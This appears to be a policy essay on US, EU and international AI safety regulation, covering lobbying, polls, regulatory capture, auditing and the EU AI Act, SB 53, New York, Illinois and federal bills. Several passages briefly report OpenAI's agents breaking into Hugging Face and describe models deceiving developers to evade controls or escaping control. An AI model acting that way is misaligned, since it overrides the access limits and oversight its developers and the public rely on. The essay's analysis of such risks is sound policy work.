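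Campaign spending figures don't include direct lobbying, which may work best on subjects few voters follow. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. After a scandal drew attention to the sales in November 2026, members of both parties pushed for tighter controls. Nvidia had much more room to influence the policy before the scandal, when few people were following it.

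### What voters want and what they can control

Most Americans (66%) want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%), independents (56%) and frequent AI users (62%) want more.

People seem more or less cautious depending on what the pollster asks. The strongest support for caution in the table below comes from a May poll in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Two other questions come from a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

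| What the poll asked | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% | 32% | UA.News |
| Would slowing down AI be good or bad? | 55% | 13% | The Straits Times |
| Should the government put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% | 19% | Fox News |
| Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the world? | 73% | 23% | The Straits Times |

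The questions are paraphrased. Support is lowest for a pause, the most specific policy, and highest for "the public interest", which nearly everyone favours and which could include innovation. None of the questions mentions higher prices or delayed medicines, so the answers don't show how much people would give up for safety.

Many voters also share the critics' doubts about government. In January 2026, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

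AI is still not most voters' main concern. In October, 21% of Americans placed it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation. But the share choosing AI had tripled since December 2025, and politicians find it harder to ignore an issue as more voters care about it.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of their candidates had campaigned against the AI industry. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, and the data centres may have mattered more. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers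 Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

The same researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August about data centres in their communities, and 65% opposed them. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life, 10% the cost of electricity and water, and 13% a broader distrust of AI and the industry. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology, though this doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

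Olson's theory helps explain why data centres became the issue. A data centre brings noise and higher bills to a particular town, whose residents know which company is responsible and can easily meet to oppose it. The risk that someone will use a model to start a pandemic is spread over everybody, and no town has a special reason to fight it. A legislator could respond to the election and please many voters by restricting data centres, without requiring any safety tests.

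Voters can put AI safety on the agenda, but they have much less control over the details. Legislators, officials and lobbyists will settle which companies a law covers, what a test must include and how large the fines are. In the new Congress, some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take subjects away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass.

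### The economists' letter

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now". It said AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. By 15 July it had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, as Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

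Such wide agreement does not settle the worry about government failure, even though economists know the arguments of Stigler and Olson well. The statement has only four sentences and calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without specifying any. Both a tax credit for retraining workers and a ban on superintelligence would fit that description. The only specific risk the statement mentions is that many people could lose their jobs. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

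Some signatories went further in separate comments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces, and the economist Anton Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, warned that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The letter is good evidence that economists of different politics think governments should prepare for powerful AI. It gives little support to any particular safety rule, and it doesn't explain how governments would avoid capture.

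### People who live under another country's rules

A model trained in California or Hangzhou can harm somebody in Kenya, who has no vote in the United States or China. US law bars most foreigners from donating to American election campaigns, and even Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. Clark and Hadfield describe a general mismatch between AI, which operates worldwide, and regulators, whose powers usually stop at a border.

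Foreigners benefit from many rules written to protect other people. If a US law makes it harder to design a pandemic virus, Kenyans gain as much safety as Americans do. Foreigners are more likely to lose out when the risk falls mainly on them. Suppose a model's weaknesses threatened only old software that Kenyan hospitals still used but American hospitals had replaced. A US senator would win few votes by demanding expensive safeguards to protect Kenyan patients.

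A government can bargain for its people by making safety a condition of selling AI in its market. The European Union can do this fairly well, because it has about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers. Kenya's market is worth much less to a developer, who might withdraw the product instead of complying. Losing access to either market would not threaten a developer that has no customers there, or a criminal who uses the model from another country. People outside the developer's country may therefore need an international agreement to protect them, but countries with more bargaining power would probably have more say in its terms.

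### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The White House told Reuters that its priority was a booming economy with many opportunities for workers (*Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", but his argument about China could be right even if the danger is real.

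If American developers stopped and Chinese developers did not, the same dangerous system might appear a little later, and the United States would have less influence over its use. The United States might also face a rival with better weapons and a faster-growing economy. Regulation would then have left Americans much worse off without making them safer.

This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers. A test that delays each release by a month, while research continues, would leave them seven months ahead. A two-year ban on all development would put them 16 months behind unless Chinese developers stopped too.

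How much risk a government should accept to be first also depends on the danger. If the main threat is a hostile government with better AI, being first may justify some extra risk. But if nobody knows how to control the system, a country gains little by building it first. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams took fewer precautions the more they minded a rival winning. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations could behave similarly, and each could cite the other's haste as a reason to hurry.

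A government can protect a lead in other ways, for example by limiting exports of advanced chips. By 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. One argument for such sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government willing to let companies sell advanced chips to its rival will find it hard to argue that a month of safety tests would make it lose the race.

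Most American voters rank the risks differently from Trump. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 poll preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that competition with China was an important concern but should not come first. Voter polls cannot show how quickly China would catch up if American development slowed.

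The objection is strong against a long ban by one country but weak against reporting duties and short tests. If both countries accepted the same limit, neither would have to give up its position, though each would need to check that the other was complying. In the May Fox News poll, American voters were split, with 51% wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting to act independently.

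### Can governments make capture harder?

Independent auditors could give a regulator information that doesn't come from the developer, but the reliability of that information depends heavily on who pays them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

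A government could pay for AI audits in the same way, with a charge on frontier developers. Finding auditors with no ties to the industry would be harder, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to. Requiring auditors to wait before taking jobs with developers would help, but would also discourage some of the best candidates.

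Publishing the evidence behind a rule lets journalists, academics and competitors look for mistakes or favours. If a regulator exempts a kind of model, for example, it should have to publish the test results that justify the exemption and a record of who asked for it. Some results would have to stay secret because they could help criminals. Developers would want to use that exception to hide embarrassing results, so someone else should decide what to withhold.

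An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that has become useless or serves only the industry. But if a law expires after five years, its supporters must assemble a majority again and a determined industry needs only to block them, whereas opponents of a permanent law must persuade Congress to repeal it. Expiry dates therefore suit severe or experimental rules, such as a temporary ban. A basic duty to report accidents could stay in force while an independent body reviewed it every few years.

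Citizens' panels deal more directly with Olson's problem. A government picks people at random, pays them to study a question for several weekends and asks for their advice. One voter among millions has little reason to learn about AI testing, but one of 100 panel members has a real chance of affecting the recommendation. Lobbyists can't know in advance whom to win over. Ireland used such a panel, with 99 citizens and a chair, before its 2018 referendum on abortion. A panel on AI could include people from other countries.

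The people who choose a panel's question, reading and expert witnesses can still steer it. If developers supplied most of the experts, the panel's members might hear a lot about the drawbacks of delay and very little about accidents. To reduce this risk, two opposing teams could each choose half the witnesses. Even then, legislators could ignore advice they disliked, as they can ignore a commissioner for future generations.

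R Street would rely more on private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters. It argues that these bodies can fit their rules to different kinds of AI, and that one whose certificates proved worthless would lose business to a better competitor. It cites credit-rating agencies as a precedent. Clark and Hadfield treat the same agencies as a warning because the agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by giving high ratings to risky mortgage investments. The banks that issued the investments had paid for the ratings.

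A private certificate might work well for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, since the hospital suffers if the certificate is wrong. Like a safety label, it would do much less for outsiders, who have no say in choosing the certifier.

Clark and Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI when they wrote, propose a compromise called a regulatory market:

1. The government sets the result that companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones.
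2. It licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profit organisations, to work out how companies can achieve that result.
3. Each company must buy the services of one of them, and the private regulators compete for its custom.
4. The government supervises the private regulators and the market they work in.

Competition among private regulators could attract money and technical talent that government agencies lack, and a regulator licensed in several countries could use the same methods in all of them. Unlike under self-regulation, elected governments would still decide how much safety to require.

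But a company also has a reason to choose a lenient regulator. Suppose two regulators each charge a developer $10 million, but one requires $90 million of safety work and the other requires $20 million. A developer that cares only about costs will choose the second unless the government can tell that the second regulator's methods don't work. Officials can count crashes to check a drone regulator's methods, but a careless regulator responsible for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened could have a perfect record for years.

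Private regulators would also have very few frontier developers to compete for. If three developers paid most of the fees, a regulator that lost one could lose a third of its income, so it would be reluctant to order a delay. The government could instead assign developers to regulators at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient regulator, but the regulators would depend on the government for both their licences and their clients. A developer with enough influence over the office that controls both could weaken every regulator.

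## What reasons do existing AI laws and bills give, and do the rules fit them?

Legislators often explain a law at its start, in findings or, in the European Union, in numbered recitals. These passages show what problem the lawmakers thought they were solving, though they impose no duties themselves. We can compare that problem with what the law requires companies to do.

| Law | Reasons given | Main duties before harm occurs | Who enforces them |
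|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), duties for models with "systemic risk" | A single market, health, safety and fundamental rights | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | European Commission, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk and patchy voluntary reporting | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
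| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A state financial regulator and the Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | The bill opens with definitions, not findings | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Europe's market law

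The first recital of the EU AI Act gives its purpose as improving the internal market, meaning free trade among member states, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The emphasis on trade is partly a legal necessity, because the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and most of the act rests on a treaty article that allows laws that help the internal market work. We therefore can't infer from it that lawmakers cared more about trade than about safety.

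The act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. One recital lists such risks, including help with making weapons, models that copy themselves and loss of human control. Another gives unequal information as a reason: firms that build on a model need to understand it, but its developer knows most about it.

These duties fit the argument from external costs well, because developers must reduce risks as well as describe them. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. But developers must assess systemic risks "at Union level", so a danger to Kenyan hospitals alone seems to fall outside the duty.

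The EU act is also unusual in treating weak bargaining power as a reason for rules. When the Commission decides whether to add a use of AI to the act's separate "high-risk" list, it must consider whether the people affected could realistically opt out and whether there is an imbalance of power between them and the organisation using the system. Software that sorts job applications is already on the list, so the rejected applicant will have some protection once the relevant duties take effect. Those duties fall mainly on the software's supplier and the employer, not on the developer of the underlying model.

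The duties for general-purpose models do not mention future generations. A recital on ethical principles calls for monitoring AI's long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy, but it is not legally binding.

### California's promise to be open

In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), California legislators warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if developers do not take reasonable precautions. They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They wanted to give the government and the public accurate information without burdening smaller companies. The legislators did not mention market failure or bargaining power in the findings, though they were plainly describing a problem of unequal information.

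The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The victims can live anywhere, so deaths in Kenya count as much as deaths in Los Angeles. The law does nothing for the rejected job applicant. It also doesn't mention future people, and the "single incident" requirement fits an explosion better than a poison that builds up in the soil over two centuries.

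The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights.

This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them. If its framework describes weak tests, it complies by running weak tests. It may also lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

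The penalties are small too. Suppose a developer's framework promises a month of tests, which would cost $100 million in delayed or lost sales. Skipping the tests might bring a fine of $1 million. The developer could face several penalties, and the lawsuit would damage its reputation, but the fine itself would hardly affect the decision. By contrast, under the European limit of 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

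The legislators seem to have understood how little they were requiring. In their last finding, they wrote that they intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part" on developers taking due care. They did not write a general duty to take such care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* still says the law creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. This is true in the narrow sense that a court can compare what a company did with what it had promised.

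Someone must notice that a developer has broken a promise before SB 53 can be enforced. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

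### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban comes closer to a duty of care than anything in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed a complete rewrite and that legislative leaders strengthened it before she signed.

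Hochul had a point, because a company cannot easily predict what a court will consider unreasonable. But negligence law has long used equally vague standards, and they make companies think about strangers whom no specific rule mentions. The New York State Senate's text of the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban and repeats California's sentence about due care almost word for word.

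New York did add a regulator. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it and enforce parts of it. The department can also write further rules, which could fill gaps as the technology changes, though the large developers will know its officials far better than the outsiders will.

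Illinois went further on checking by becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Pritzker said the law made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). He put economic growth beside safety, much as the European recitals do.

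The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report with redactions.

These are sensible protections, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors at random. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. An honest auditor could therefore pass a company that faithfully followed an inadequate framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. None of the three states has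 taken the next step, which is to set a minimum standard for what the framework must achieve.

### Can outsiders use what companies disclose?

A customer who reads that a model failed a safety test can choose another one. Disclosure helps an outsider, who did not choose the model, only if somebody else reads it and can act on it, such as a regulator, a journalist, an insurer or a court.

This indirect protection can be real. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's voluntary programme because the law had made factories report their toxic emissions. People living near the factories could benefit from the study without reading the reports. SB 53 likewise bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks, which should make their public statements more useful than the voluntary promises of 2023.

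However, much of the most important information goes only to officials. California's public records law does not cover incident reports or developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The state will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents. Legislators feared that publishing this information could threaten public safety, which is reasonable when a report explains how someone got past a safeguard. But outsiders must then rely on the officials who read the reports, and SB 53 gives those officials little power to respond. They can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. If a developer follows its framework and truthfully reports that its next model is dangerous, SB 53 does not let California stop the release.

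Officials may never hear about some serious events either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 was already in force. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and if the damage was below $1 billion, three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" would not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' behaviour met that test. Developers should have to report near misses regardless of the answer, because these reports can warn people before anybody dies.

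Victims cannot sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. They keep whatever claims they already had, and a published framework might help them prove that a company was careless. Employees can sue over retaliation. Future people gain least. They may not even be able to read the full documents, because a developer that redacts a document must keep the full version for only five years.

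### The federal test for a new rule

US federal agencies must explain why a rule is needed before they issue it. Under President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 (1993), they should regulate only when the law requires it, when a rule is necessary to interpret the law, or when there is a "compelling public need". The order gives the example of a material failure of private markets to protect people's health and safety, the environment or the well-being of Americans. An agency must also compare the costs and benefits of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and adopt a rule only if the benefits justify the costs.

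The order has stayed in force under several presidents. Joe Biden revised it and its main guidance, Circular A-4, in 2023. Donald Trump reversed both changes in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version of the guidance. In February 2025 he extended the order's review to most of the work of independent agencies, which had been exempt. He also told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one, so a safety rule that passed the market-failure test could still be held up by that requirement.

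A rule that reduced the risk of AI-assisted pandemics would have a good case for passing the test, because outsiders would bear most of the harm. Weak bargaining power is less certain to qualify. The 2003 guidance lists external costs, market power and poor information as market failures. Under that guidance, redistribution can justify a rule when Congress has created a programme for that purpose. An agency that wanted to give AI customers better contract terms would therefore have the strongest case if it showed that customers could not judge the product, or cited a law in which Congress had told it to help them.

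The guidance addresses future people more directly than any of the four AI laws. It says they cannot take part in decisions that affect them and tells agencies to consider their interests. For a rule with important effects on later generations, an agency may add a calculation that uses a lower discount rate than usual. The guidance is less favorable to foreigners, because agencies count benefits to Americans and report effects abroad separately.

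Congress and the states do not have to meet this test. If Congress passed a law telling the Commerce Department to require AI audits, the department would not need to prove a market failure, because the law would require the rule. Although the order can restrain an agency that regulates too much, it gives no one a right to sue an agency for doing too little.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The bill was introduced on 23 July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities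 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This would let officials act on an alarming report, a power that none of the three states' laws adds to its disclosure rules.

Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

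Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, the same thresholds that California uses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

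Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked by calling its model unsafe. It could also cause a delay in an emergency that the FRONTIER Act's order would avoid. The required level of harm is not very demanding, since a moderately serious biological attack could exceed it, but the required probability is harder to meet. If tests suggest a one in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A judge might still not consider such an unlikely event a foreseeable, near-term risk. The "near-term" requirement would also exclude harms that fall mainly on future people.

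Anthropic's earlier framework, on which the draft builds, applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would cover Anthropic but exempt start-ups, which counts against the suspicion that the company wants rules mainly to keep out newcomers. Anthropic could still gain, however, if a federal law replaced stricter state ones.

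Senators have also discussed a duty of care, which would require a developer to take reasonable precautions whether or not it had promised them. This would fit the argument from external costs better than disclosure does, and would restore some of what New York gave up. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty, outsiders would depend on that agency to protect them. If victims could sue, the duty would be a form of liability, which works poorly when victims cannot identify who harmed them or the company cannot pay. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

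The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. The ban could already cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face if a model needed to meet only one criterion, but it might apply too late if a model had to meet all of them.

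### What a federal law would take away

The FRONTIER Act came from a June 2026 draft that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on how developers build AI models. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that the draft would have kept state rules on the use of AI, as well as general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. But Trahan's office said it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. The preemption would also have covered a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

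The three states' frontier AI laws differ little so far, although companies have a fair complaint about following 50 different sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws use the same core template. One safety framework could probably satisfy most of their requirements, and the differences cost little for companies with revenue above $500 million.

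The reworked FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. If Congress required incident reports within a week, federal law would override California's 15-day limit but not the 72-hour limit in the Illinois bill. Some rules would be harder to compare, such as a federal audit every two years by an auditor the government chose and a yearly state audit by one the developer chose. Developers would have good reason to ask a court which is stricter.

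Full preemption would remove state enforcers as well as particular duties. A developer that misleads the public about its safety work may now have to answer to three elected state attorneys general. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so outsiders would depend much more on the Commerce Department. If the department's leaders were close to the industry or uninterested, a state could not step in on those subjects. States also preempt their own cities. SB 53 overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state. The case for preemption is therefore good only when the federal rule is at least as protective and somebody can be relied on to enforce it.

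### Does international law already require regulation?

People in other countries cannot easily use any of these domestic arguments. They could instead cite *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues that states already have an international duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

The argument has three steps. First, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, not just of environmental law. Second, the human right to life obliges states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies and natural disasters. Third, experts take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, though they disagree about its probability. On this argument, a state that waits for proof of the danger fails in its duty to protect people.

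The second step is the most convincing. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near people's homes. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court has said that states may be responsible for serious harm abroad that began on their territory. A Kenyan patient's right to life therefore does not depend on whether the patient can vote in California or has anything to offer a developer. The UN committee has also mentioned future generations' ability to enjoy that right, though only in connection with the environment.

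The first step is much weaker. In their footnotes, Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general international law. They also cite a scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. The International Court of Justice has also declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof, so a state would not necessarily have to make developers prove their models safe.

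The right-to-life cases also cover less than the argument needs. A waste site is a known hazard with identifiable neighbours. In cases about protecting particular people from violence, the European Court has looked for a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues point out that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) the UN committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, but the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, though it would have to use that time to do so.

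Even if the duty exists, states can choose among many ways to meet it. Druzin and colleagues do not say what form regulation should take, and they accept that human rights law places no direct duty on companies. They say existing laws fail to address the existential threat. That seems too harsh on the EU's law, whose recitals name loss of control, and SB 53 also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. A government could plausibly claim that laws like these already meet its obligation, and a court would need a standard for judging whether they were too weak.

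The countries with the leading AI developers are the hardest to hold to account under human rights law. China has signed the treaty on civil and political rights but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the UN committee, and it has never joined the American Convention on Human Rights. A victim in Kenya would struggle to find a court that could order either government to act. The right to life gives states good legal grounds to investigate AI risks and supervise the companies that create them, but no court has yet held that a state must do so for a danger as uncertain as human extinction from AI.
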